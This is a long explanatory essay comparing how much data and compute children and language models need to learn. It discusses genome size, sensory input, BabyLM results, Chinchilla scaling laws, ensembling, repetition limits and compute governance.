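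One pass over that much text with a 100-trillion-parameter network would take about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. The compute used to train Llama 3.1 would be enough for about 450 passes. Gwern writes in one place that the network would train for relatively few steps and in another that it would need many, so it is unclear how much compute it would need. Either way, he expects finding a recipe that works to be very expensive.

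He suggests a cheaper test on arithmetic. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems and check whether, as they scale up training, errors on those problems fall faster with his method than with the standard one. Average scores could hide the effect, because a network that had memorised more might do better on easy problems.

Gwern labels the essay speculative and rates his confidence in it as "unlikely". It is useful here mostly as an example of how the brain's size could matter without being enough. If he is right, a developer who built a much larger network and trained it as usual would see little benefit, and might wrongly conclude that compute can't replace data.

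### Would limits on compute still work?

Compute governance means controlling AI development through the hardware it needs, for example by monitoring large collections of chips or restricting who can buy them. If Byrnes is right that one gaming GPU will be enough to train AGI, compute governance would become nearly useless once someone found the algorithm. Knoche expects training to need at least a thousand times more compute than the best gaming GPU provides, and concludes that compute governance will probably stay relevant.

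Knoche reasons that as developers use up the easy improvements, which save both data and compute, techniques that save data only by using more compute will become the norm. As an example of the first kind, he cites Lee and colleagues (2026), who briefly trained a model on patterns from simple simulated grids before training it on language, which it then learned faster. An example of the second kind is having a model write new documents based on existing ones.

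That is a reasonable guess about known techniques, but it can't rule out an unknown one that saves both. Knoche acknowledges that he may lack imagination about what other algorithms are possible. The brain doesn't settle the question either. If each synapse performs ten operations a second, a gaming GPU that did 10^14 useful operations a second would take about 60 years to match the computation in a child's first 12 years. A thousand of them would take about three weeks, if memory were no obstacle. Byrnes would be wrong about the single GPU, but a thousand is still a small number to monitor. Limits on compute would stay mostly effective only if human-like learning needed an amount closer to what the largest developers use today.

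Knoche is also much less sure that running a model takes a lot of compute than he is about training one. A developer could train a system on a huge cluster and then compress it until it fits on a gaming GPU. He doubts that the small copy could improve much on that hardware, because continual learning would still take a lot of compute. But if someone stole or published such a model, limits on training would do little to stop people using it.

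### One training run, many copies

An AI company can pay for training once and then run as many copies as it likes, whereas every person has to learn separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model for one kind of office work costs $1 billion and training a person costs $50,000, so the model costs 20,000 times as much to train. Suppose also that a worker earns $60,000 a year, that running a copy that does the same work costs $10,000 a year, and that the company replaces the model after one year.

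Each copy saves $50,000, so the company recovers the $1 billion cost of training with 20,000 copies. With a million copies, training adds only $1,000 to the cost of each copy. If the model learned so inefficiently that training cost $10 billion, training would add $10,000 per copy, and each copy would still cost a third of a worker's wage.

The same numbers show why a company might turn down a more data-efficient model. For a company running a million copies, even a model that cost nothing to train would be a worse choice if its size added more than $1,000 a year to the cost of running each copy. The company could try to avoid that extra cost by compressing the large model into a small one. Unless that worked, the gap could persist for commercial reasons even after someone knew how to close it.

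Dwarkesh disagrees with Knoche about the cause of the gap, but both think AI could automate work despite it. Dwarkesh argues that companies can train models directly on the common tasks of accountants, analysts and software engineers. It wouldn't make sense to train a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub, the code-sharing site, before becoming a competent programmer, but it can make sense to train a model that way if it has a huge number of users. Knoche thinks AI could automate jobs quickly even if it stayed 100 times less data-efficient than people.

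Training a model is harder to justify for rare or fast-changing work. If only 500 people do a job, the $1 billion training run adds $2 million per copy. Knoche expects people to keep an advantage where automating the work would cost more than the wages it saves, and where they can adapt to new situations faster than a company can train a model to handle them. When a copy has to learn one client's habits, the cost of that learning can't be spread across a million copies.

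## What people already have before they start to learn

Comparing a child's 100 million words with a model's trillions leaves out what the child inherited through evolution and everything the child has seen, heard and touched. A language model usually starts from random parameters and must learn nearly everything from its training data. Knoche therefore considers many of the most striking comparisons unfair. Dwarkesh thinks most of the gap would remain even after accounting for evolution and the senses.

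### How much the genome can carry

If evolution is a kind of pretraining, its results have to reach each child mainly through the genome. Dwarkesh argues that the genome is too small for this. He puts it at 3 GB, while the parameters of a frontier model take up terabytes.

His figure is four times too high, and the correct one helps his argument. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each has four possibilities and so takes two bits, which makes the whole genome 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (It would take 3 GB if each base pair needed a full byte.) Only 1 to 2% of the genome codes for proteins, and the genome has to describe the rest of the body as well as the brain.

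At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up 350 GB, nearly 500 times as much as the genome. Storing one bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times as much as the genome. The genome is therefore too small to specify the strength of each connection separately. Those strengths must come from experience, chance, or rules that each apply to many connections.

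The size argument isn't quite conclusive, though. If Byrnes is right that the brain holds at most 100 billion bits of learned information, the genome is only about 17 times too small. The largest version of GPT-2 would even fit in the genome's roughly 750 megabytes if a developer rounded each of its 1.5 billion parameters to four bits. Evolution hasn't stored a language in the genome, since babies learn whichever language they grow up with, but it could have stored something about objects, faces or space.

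Knoche estimates that a token of English text carries about 4 bits of information, after accounting for how predictable text is. By that estimate, the genome holds as much information as 1.5 billion tokens, a ten-thousandth of the text used to train Llama 3.1. A child can't inherit more than this through its genes, however many animals lived and died during its evolution.

### Learning rules, wiring and rewards

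A small amount of information can still save a lot of data. Before a training run, developers choose the learning rate, the arrangement of the network's layers and the loss function. These choices would fit in a short file, but a bad choice can ruin the run. Dwarkesh thinks evolution probably found good choices of this kind, and that the brain then does the equivalent of training its parameters within one lifetime.

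Adam Marblestone, a researcher who works on neuroscience and AI, suggests in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that evolution may have built many complicated loss functions for different areas of the brain and different stages of development. Machine learning mostly uses simple ones, such as the error in predicting the next token. The brain's loss functions, which he compares to "a lot of Python code", would together give each part of the brain a curriculum.

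Innate rewards could work in a similar way. Suppose an infant's brain makes it rewarding to look at faces. Encoding that preference might take very little of the genome, but the infant would then collect thousands of hours of useful examples without anyone arranging them. Knoche lists hunger, pain, social signals, curiosity and surprise as likely rewards. His best evidence is for curiosity. Programs that get a bonus for reaching new situations can succeed at video games in which points are very rare. This shows that one simple drive can prevent a lot of blind searching, but we can't infer much from it about how children learn language.

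Knoche expects that developers can copy simple drives like curiosity, but thinks that rediscovering the drives evolution tuned to human life would take compute. According to Knoche, Byrnes doubts that rewards explain much of the gap, although Byrnes has written a great deal about them. If Marblestone is right, current methods lack something that people have. The missing part would be more like a long list of design choices than a new principle of learning, and developers could search for it by trying many variants.

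Training language models on a curriculum has not worked well so far, and Knoche notes that it brought little improvement in BabyLM. This is weak evidence against Marblestone's view, because putting easy text before hard text is a much smaller change than using different loss functions at different stages.

### How much a child sees

In slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard, the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a 4-year-old has taken in far more data than a language model. Knoche reworks the calculation with several different numbers.

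| | LeCun, to age 4 | Knoche, to age 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Optic nerve fibres | 2 million | 1 million per eye, counted as 1.2 million because the eyes see much the same things |
| Data per fibre | 80 bits a second | 10 bits a second |
| Time awake | 58 million seconds | 200 million seconds |
| Visual data | 1.15 petabytes | 300 terabytes |
| Model's text, at 2 bytes per token | 10 trillion tokens, 20 terabytes | 40 trillion tokens, 80 terabytes |
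| Ratio | 57 | 4 |

The biggest correction is to the data per fibre. LeCun assumed 10 bytes a second, but Koch and colleagues (2006) estimated about 10 bits a second from measurements on guinea-pig retinas. If Knoche also counts text at 4 bits per token instead of 16, the ratio rises from 4 to 15. The higher figure favours the child, because counting text at 4 bits removes most of its repetition, while much of the repetition in the visual data remains. For Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens, the same method gives a ratio between 10 and 40.

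So a 12-year-old has received somewhat more raw data than the largest models that publish their figures, and the millionfold gap disappears. But most of what a person sees is nearly the same as what they saw a moment earlier. At Knoche's rate, a child who spends an hour looking at a bedroom ceiling receives 43 billion bits, or 2.7 billion tokens of text at two bytes each, yet would learn very little from most of that data.

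Nobody has a good way to correct for this. Dwarkesh estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens through the senses before adulthood, but he doesn't show how he got that figure. Knoche's estimate for visual data alone would come to 150 trillion tokens by age 12. If the right number were 100 billion, Llama 3.1 would still have used 150 times as much data as a person.

The content of what a child sees may matter more than the amount. Knoche gives the example of a child who hears "zebra" as someone points at a striped animal. The child already divides the world into objects and animals, so it only has to attach a word to something it can recognise. A model trained only on text has to infer what a zebra is from the words that tend to appear near "zebra". This could explain why children need so few words, even if most of the visual data is redundant.

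### Blind and deafblind people

In a comment on Knoche's post, Byrnes replied that people born blind, and people who are both deaf and blind, are basically as smart and competent as everyone else, except where the missing sense directly matters. He thinks more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, but says he didn't check the figure. If he is right, a person born blind would take in less than 3 terabytes by age 12, instead of 300. That is well below the 80 terabytes of text in Knoche's calculation. Dwarkesh makes the same argument, and neither cites a study.

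This is a strong objection to the idea that people are intelligent because they see so much, but a weaker one to the idea that children need some experience of the world besides language. A blind child still handles objects, moves around and finds out what happens when it drops things. Knoche also thinks hearing, touch, balance and the sense of body position might together provide roughly as many bits as vision, which would leave a blind child with about half of what a sighted child receives. The objection depends partly on this estimate, which nobody in the exchange established.

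Deafblind people are the hardest case for explanations of human learning that rely on the quantity of sensory data, but many of them could once see or hear. Helen Keller, the best-known example, lost both senses at 19 months. The most informative cases would be people born deafblind who learned language through touch.

Dwarkesh adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than the 200 million tokens he cites and are still fully intelligent. But he doesn't give a count, and a deaf child in a signing family may see a great deal of language. Byrnes also says a fair comparison should include training images, since many current models learn from pictures as well as text.

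### Taking familiar cues away from people

People bring their existing knowledge to every new task, so researchers can test how much it helps by changing a task so that the knowledge no longer applies. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and reaches a door. The researchers didn't tell players the goal. They changed how the game looked or responded, kept its structure the same, and had 120 new people play each version.

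| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects become plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background hides which surfaces are solid | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading looks, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Background hides solid surfaces, and no two platforms or ladders match | 7.6 | 14.8 |
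| Decoy blocks hide the real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues removed together | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, players wandered almost at random. Many gave up, so the researchers had to raise the pay, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the game. The average time to solve the game probably understates the difficulty, since many people gave up without solving it.

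Masking the cues slowed people about elevenfold. Dubey and colleagues compared people with a machine on a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for the reinforcement learning systems of the time. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 when unfamiliar textures replaced the familiar ones. A program with a curiosity reward needed about 4 million with either set of textures. Changing the textures only halved the gap, from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. If removing every cue had slowed people elevenfold here too, the gap would still have been about 120-fold.

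Better learning may not explain the remaining 120-fold difference, because the players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they had an extremely hard time finishing the game themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. Even an excellent learner would slow down without its most useful assumptions, so one commenter on Knoche's post goes too far in taking results like these to imply that people learn in much the same way as ordinary algorithms.

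It is also unclear how many of these assumptions people inherit. Dubey and colleagues point out that the most useful ones tend to appear earliest. By about 2 months, infants expect objects to move as connected wholes, but they can't tell a safe step from a cliff until about 18 months. Anything they learn in those months comes from experience, and that experience should be counted as data. If childhood knowledge explains why adults learn fast, we still have to explain how children got that knowledge.

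### Giving a machine the right assumptions

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes the opposite experiment, which built human-like assumptions into a program called EMPA and compared it with 300 people on 90 simple video games. All the objects were plain coloured blocks, so nobody could guess from an object's appearance what it did.

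EMPA starts with built-in assumptions that a game contains kinds of objects, that objects of the same kind behave alike, and that things happen when objects touch. It keeps track of which rules would explain what it has seen. To learn more, it brings together kinds of objects that it hasn't yet seen touch. It then plans its next moves by simulating the game under the most likely rules.

EMPA was within a factor of ten of human learning efficiency on 79 of the 90 games and did better than people on about two-thirds of them. The researchers measured efficiency by how many levels a player won and how few actions it took. A standard deep reinforcement learning system was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the games.

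A learner can clearly be very fast if it has the right assumptions, but EMPA's assumptions were almost perfect for these games. It describes rules in a subset of the language in which the games were written, and it receives a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. With ten kinds of object, there are over 3.6 × 10^37 possible sets of rules, but a learner could find the right set with about 125 well-chosen yes-or-no questions, since each answer can rule out half of the remaining sets. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the approach would work as well in a world that matches its assumptions less closely.

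Knowledge of objects wasn't enough by itself. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced EMPA's deliberate exploration with random moves, it failed badly at many games, and removing parts of its planning also hurt its performance. EMPA also had an advantage over the human players, because the game waited while it planned but kept running for them. Some of its efficiency therefore came from doing more computation before each action, which is what we would expect if the price of compute explains why AI needs more data. A person still had to supply EMPA's assumptions, and the researchers leave open how far a machine could learn them from experience.

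### Machines that see what a chick or a child sees

Another way to make the comparison fair is to give a machine the same experience as an animal. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) did this in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, using results from an earlier experiment on newborn chicks. The chicks hatched in darkness and lived alone for a week in chambers where the only object was a shape on a screen, turning through 60 degrees. In the second week, each chick saw this shape from new angles on one wall and an unfamiliar shape on another. The chicks recognised the familiar shape from all 11 new views, spending more time with it than with the unfamiliar one.

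The researchers recreated the chamber in a video-game engine and recorded 80,000 images as a virtual chick moved around in it. They trained vision transformers, which are networks with very few built-in assumptions about images, on these recordings. The networks learned without labels, by treating images close together in time as similar. A simple classifier then used what they had learned to tell the two shapes apart, and did about as well as the chicks or better.

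The networks went over their 80,000 images 100 times, for a total of 8 million views. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn's visual system processes about 430,000 images in its first day, or about 3 million in a week at the same rate. On that estimate, the networks needed fewer different images than a chick but relied on repeating them.

The classifier makes the comparison with the chicks less fair. In the main test, the researchers trained it on 11,000 labelled images at a time, showing both shapes from 11 of the 12 ranges of views. The chicks never got labels and hadn't seen the second shape before testing. The networks still did about as well as the chicks when the labelled images came from only one range of views, and a version without any labels beat chance. The experiment is good evidence that a general network can learn this one visual skill from a newborn's surroundings,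 but it doesn't test reasoning or whether a network could choose where to look.

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues tried something similar with words. They trained a network on about 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match images with the words people were saying as each image was recorded. When it had to choose which of four pictures went with a word, it was right 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

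Those 61 hours were about 1% of the time the child was awake, so a network can begin to connect words with objects from much less than a child's full experience. But the researchers gave it written transcripts, so it didn't have to pick words out of speech. It learned only from recordings, so it couldn't ask for things and see what happened. Matching a word to a picture is also much simpler than using it in conversation.

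Adding pictures hasn't yet made language models learn language faster. A paper in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* confirmed earlier findings that models trained on both images and text tend to do worse than text-only models on tests of language alone. But captioned images are a poor substitute for a child's experience, so the senses may still be important.

### A child's worth of words

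BabyLM's standard tracks now allow only ten passes over the text but set no limit on compute, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a round that also had a track for learning through interaction. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the 2026 round, which adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

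The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was trained to fill in hidden words, with the choice of which words to hide adjusted during training. Several other strong entries combined this with predicting the next word. Mayer Martins and colleagues report that in earlier rounds, too, the most promising improvements came from changes to the network's design and training objective. So the standard approach wastes some data, and researchers with modest resources can find better ones.

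*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes an entry for the 2026 round, a model that learns to divide words into pieces while it trains. Its scores after training on 100 million words are still uneven. The baseline is a GPT-2 model from the organisers.

| Test | Guessing | Baseline | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence | 50% | 75% | 78% |
| Questions and dialogue | 50% | 65% | 69% |
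| Knowledge of the physical and social world | 50% | 54% | 55% |
| Which properties a kind of thing inherits | 50% | 56% | 58% |
| Practical physical reasoning | 37.5% | 37% | 40% |
| Keeping track of objects through a story | 20% | 17% | 22% |

The models have learned a good deal of grammar, which counts against the claim that children must be born with detailed grammatical knowledge to learn from so few words. On most tests of world knowledge, the models do little better than guessing. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* treats the world-knowledge and object-tracking tests as noisier than the main grammar test, so small differences between models may mean little. Other training can help with object tracking. Mayer Martins and colleagues trained a small model to write stories, and its object-tracking score rose from 30% to 33% after feedback on the stories, although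 nobody had designed the feedback to improve object tracking.

The models also don't seem to learn the way people do. Wilcox et al. (2025), reviewing the first round, conclude that a human amount of text is enough for models to learn robust generalisations about language, though not yet through mechanisms that people might plausibly use. In the tests by Mayer Martins and colleagues, the models' predictions were only weakly related to how long people spent reading each word.

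Large models are already better than people at memorising text. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reports that these models can sometimes memorise a passage after a handful of exposures, far fewer than a person would need. People forget most of the exact words but still learn what they need.

Both explanations of the gap can account for the poor scores on world knowledge. Children learn about the world mostly by living in it, and text may be a slow way to learn the same things. Or current methods may be bad at using limited evidence to work out how the world behaves.

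The entrants have also used very little compute. Training a small model for ten passes over 100 million words takes about 10^18 FLOP. Even on the low estimate of ten operations a second per synapse, a child's brain does about 200,000 times as much by age 12. The rules would let an entrant use far more compute by training a much larger network. BabyLM's results so far therefore show what small models can learn from about as many words as a child hears, but not what a model with a brain's worth of compute could learn from them.

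## How much text extra compute can replace

Scaling laws can be used to estimate roughly how much text a developer could save by using a larger model. Developers can also use compute to repeat the text, rewrite it or train several models on it. The best evidence on those uses comes from experiments in which researchers train on a small, fixed amount of text without limiting compute.

### The Chinchilla law

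In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted a formula to the results, which people call the Chinchilla law after a model that came out of the same work:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, assuming the model sees each token once. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having too little text. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, at rates set by the exponents a and b.

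Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.08, or 1.82. This is only an illustration, because Meta used different text and divided it into tokens differently.

### What a larger model could save

A developer can reach the same loss with less text by training a larger model. A larger model has a smaller parameter term, A/N^a, so the data term, B/D^b, can grow by the same amount. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term would vanish, and the data term could grow to the original sum of the two. This would increase the data term by a factor of 1 + k, where k is the original parameter term divided by the original data term. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^b, the developer could cut the text by a factor of (1 +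 k)^(1/b).

For a compute-optimal model, k, the ratio of the parameter term to the data term, depends only on the exponents a and b. If the compute budget, 6 × N × D, is fixed, a model that is 1% larger must use about 1% less text. This lowers the parameter term by about a percent of its value and raises the data term by about b percent of its value. At the optimum these changes cancel, so a times the parameter term equals b times the data term, and k = b/a. The Chinchilla exponents give k = 0.82, so (1 + k)^(1/b) = 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

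Dwarkesh rounds this to about 10, and adds that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) supports him. Its exponents, estimated from newer text, are quite different (0.283 for parameters and 0.435 for data) but also give 8.5. But halving both Chinchilla exponents would square the saving, to about 73.

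Most of the saving comes early. These figures follow from the same formula, starting from a compute-optimal model and keeping the loss the same.

| Model size | Text needed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times larger | 3.7 times less | 2.7 times more |
| 100 times larger | 6.0 times less | 17 times more |
| 1,000 times larger | 7.3 times less | 137 times more |
| Unlimited | 8.5 times less | Unlimited |

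Dwarkesh was answering people who hope that models will learn as efficiently as the brain once they match it in size. He puts frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters and the brain at 100 trillion synapses. By the formula, that twentyfold increase in size would reduce the text needed by a factor of only 4.5.

The reduction in text can be much larger if the starting model is far from compute-optimal. A model ten times smaller than the optimum, trained on ten times as much text, uses the same compute. Its parameter term is 3.4 times its data term, so the reduction is 4.4^(1/0.28), or about 200-fold. A factor of ten comes from removing the extra text. The remaining factor of 20 is larger than the 8.5 for a compute-optimal model because the small model has a higher loss, which is easier to match.

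Developers train small models on a great deal of text. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, for example, learned from about as much text as the largest version, 15 trillion tokens. Under the Chinchilla constants, a model with unlimited parameters could match the small version with 1/55 as much text, but would need about 1/5 as much to match the large one. Choosing a weak model to match therefore makes it easy to exaggerate how much text extra parameters can replace.

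Neither saving is nearly large enough to close the gap. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 110,000 times as many words as a 12-year-old has heard, and a fivefold saving would still leave it with over 20,000 times as many. Even a 200-fold saving would only reduce a millionfold gap to a 5,000-fold one.

### How far to trust the formula

The formula describes models that see each token once, and fits poorly when a very large model has very little text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that because the formula adds separate terms for parameters and data, it implies that a shortage of text raises loss no more for a large model than for a small one. They trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million different tokens, and found that the shortage raised loss more for larger models. The formula therefore probably overstates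 how much text unlimited parameters would replace.

Dwarkesh's calculation doesn't include uses of compute other than making the model larger, such as training on the same text repeatedly, combining several models or having a model write new text. It's a good argument against the idea that size alone will close the gap, but it doesn't set an upper limit on what compute can do.

### Two hundred million tokens and no limit on compute

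In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues combined several of these methods to see how low a loss they could reach with 200 million tokens of web text.

The first experiments took the usual approach of making the model larger and training on the same text more times. Both eventually made the loss on new text worse because the model overfit, meaning it learned details of its training text that don't carry over. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

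The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step and so discourages memorising. Developers typically set it to 0.1, but the best value for the two largest models was 3.2. With the right settings for each size, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. Extrapolating this trend gives an estimated limit of 3.43 for a single model with unlimited parameters, compared with 3.75 for the best model trained the usual way.

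Kim and colleagues then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Three 300-million-parameter models together already beat the estimated limit for one model of any size. One theory is that each model learns a different subset of the useful patterns in the text. With an unlimited number of these models, the loss would approach 3.34, or 3.27 if each model went over the text more often with weaker weight decay. The lowest loss they estimated, for an unlimited number of unlimited-size models, was 3.17. They calculated that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match it.

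That figure is an extrapolation from another extrapolation. The best ensemble they actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, reduced the text needed by a factor of 3.75. If each model made 16 passes over the text, as their rule of thumb suggests, training all five took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about 11,000 times the compute needed to train one model of the usual compute-optimal size for a single pass over the same text.

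Running an ensemble also takes a lot of compute, but the group found a way to avoid much of it. They had eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a single new model with 300 million parameters on this text and the original. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

They also found a much larger data saving, 17.5-fold, when they trained an existing Llama model further on mathematics. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% across three mathematics tests, while one model trained on the full 73 billion averaged 39.2%. But part of the improvement came from better settings, and the 73-billion-token model used settings from an earlier paper. With 4 billion tokens, just updating the parameters after smaller batches of text raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%. Better settings might have helped the 73-billion-token model too.

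A new method can also look better than it is if the method it's compared with is poorly tuned. Other researchers had found that diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, learn better from limited text than ordinary language models. Xu and colleagues compared the two. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42, so most of the apparent advantage had come from training the ordinary model badly. Randomly hiding tokens during well-tuned ordinary training still helped a little, about as much as having 1.3 times more text.

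### A constant saving or a new curve?

Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. They fitted a separate loss curve of the form E + A/D^c for the usual recipe, the single large model and the large ensemble. Here D is the amount of text, E is the lower limit on the loss, and c controls how quickly the loss falls as text increases. All three curves had c between 0.23 and 0.24 and E between 1.89 and 1.96.

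If two recipes have the same exponent and lower limit, the better one saves the same proportion of text at any scale. If it had a higher exponent, that proportion would grow with the amount of text. Kim and colleagues' result looks like a constant saving of about fivefold, so they seem to have stayed on the same kind of curve and not found the "different scaling curve" that Dwarkesh thinks people are on.

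A constant saving could in principle be enormous, but on these curves a fivefold saving means reducing the avoidable part of the loss by about a third. To make 200 million tokens worth 10,000 times as many, a recipe would have to reduce that part by almost 90%, to a loss of about 2.1 instead of 3.17. That target is very rough because the lower limit on the loss is extrapolated from small experiments, but these methods are still far from closing the gap.

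### A child's worth of text

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open contest to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens of web text. That is about 75 million words, within the range of what a 12-year-old has heard. Unlike BabyLM, the contest doesn't limit the number of passes over the text. In March 2026 Q Labs announced that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had learned as much from the 100 million tokens as a standard model would from a billion.

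Q Labs makes this claim about its own contest, but it has published its code and explained its calculation. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same lab, lists the losses that nanochat, a simple public recipe for small language models, reaches with different amounts of text. We can use that list to estimate how much text nanochat would need to match an entry's loss. The table does this for some of the records Q Labs has published and gives computing time in GPU-hours, the hours of work multiplied by the number of chips.

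| Record | Loss | GPU-hours | Equivalent text for nanochat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First baseline, 26 February | 3.402 | 6 | 390 million tokens |
| One-hour track, 26 April | 3.195 | 8 | 610 million |
| Two-hour track, 4 May | 3.144 | 16 | 750 million |
| Unlimited track, 19 March | 3.045 | 700 | 1.0 billion |
| Unlimited track, 23 April | 3.001 | 2,200 | 1.2 billion |

On the first day, training one model repeatedly on the same text with strong weight decay already gave a nearly fourfold saving. Q Labs says the nanochat baseline made only one pass over its text, whereas Kim and colleagues' baseline already repeated its text. The tenfold and fivefold figures therefore don't show that Q Labs found a method twice as good as Kim and colleagues'.

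Between the first two rows, entrants raised the saving from about 3.9-fold to 6.1-fold with almost the same compute. They made many small changes, such as reshuffling the documents and averaging parameters from different points in training. Doubling the saving from there took about 275 times as much computing time, even though the unlimited entries used many of the same improvements. A 10,000-fold saving would take about ten more doublings. These records are a thin basis for a forecast, but if each doubling kept requiring anywhere near 275 times as much compute, compute alone would never produce a saving that large.

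Better ways of using compute can reduce how much is needed to replace a given amount of text. Mandal and colleagues borrow Solomonoff's idea of combining many explanations of the data. They repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate during one training run and save a copy of the model each time it settles. Each new copy also learns from the previous copy's predictions. They then use a small amount of held-out text to decide how much weight to give each copy.

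This method needed only 56 passes to match an ensemble that had used 256. With 960 passes it reached a loss of 2.987, equivalent to training on 12.9 times as much text. It still processed about 75 times as many tokens as one pass over that much new text would. The network also runs some of its layers five times for each token, which adds compute. Except for the scores on question-and-answer tests, nearly all the results come from a single run of each setup, though spot checks suggest that repeated runs differ by only about 0.001.

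The 960-pass run used between 2 × 10^21 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, by the 6 × N × D rule with an allowance for the repeated layers. That is roughly a hundredth of what a child's brain would do by age 12, if each synapse does ten operations a second. Slowrun has still put far more compute into a child's worth of text than the BabyLM entries described earlier.

### Does the saving shrink with scale?

Even with good settings, repeating text eventually stops helping. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters, making up to 16 passes over the text. They found that extra passes still teach a model something, but each also adds to the overfitting. The simplest version of their law adds this penalty to the Chinchilla formula:

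P × R × N/U

R is the number of passes after the first, N is the number of parameters, U is the number of unique tokens, and P measures how prone a training method is to overfitting. The penalty is worse for larger models and smaller collections of text. Past a certain budget, a developer gets better results by enlarging the model and making fewer passes.

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70% and largely determined whether extra compute helped. Lovelace and colleagues measured perplexity, a version of loss that is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between. With 250 million tokens of text, they increased compute from 3 × 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP, using their law to set the model size and number of passes. With weight decay at 0.1, perplexity barely moved, from 23.4 to 23.1, so a developer who tried only that setting might have concluded that more compute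 couldn't get more out of the same text. With weight decay at 1.0, perplexity fell from 22.9 to 20.3.

Qin and colleagues covered more text, up to 30 billion tokens, and tested paraphrasing as well as repetition. They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with D + ηD′, where D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens and η (eta) is the value of each relative to a new token, on a scale from 0 to 1. As D′ grows, η falls so fast that the total benefit levels off. However much compute a developer uses, the original text can never be worth more than 1 + R* times its size in new tokens.

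In their experiments, R* fell as models grew and as the amount of text per parameter increased. Extrapolating to larger models, they suggest about four passes for a 3-billion-parameter model with a compute-optimal amount of text, and fewer for larger models. They expect paraphrasing to be ineffective for models with about 7 billion parameters or more, or with at least four times the compute-optimal amount of text. These estimates go far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had 600 million parameters.

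Their paraphrasing results may also be too favourable. The model that wrote the paraphrases had learned from trillions of tokens, and some of that knowledge could have got into its paraphrases. The researchers also didn't count the compute used to write them.

For repetition, they estimate that R* is proportional to (D/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41, which simplifies to D^−0.42 × N^0.01. So for a fixed amount of text, a larger model has almost the same R*. R* shrinks as models grow in their comparisons because they give larger models more text. The exponents are uncertain enough that this near-cancellation could be a coincidence, but if it holds, R* depends much more on the amount of text than on the size of the model.

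A company with 15 trillion tokens would gain very little from repeating them, since the formula puts R* at about 0.2. Repetition would help a lot when training a model on a child's 100 million tokens, because R* would be about 30. But even then, those tokens could be worth at most about 3 billion unrepeated ones, which is thousands of times fewer than Llama 3.1 used.

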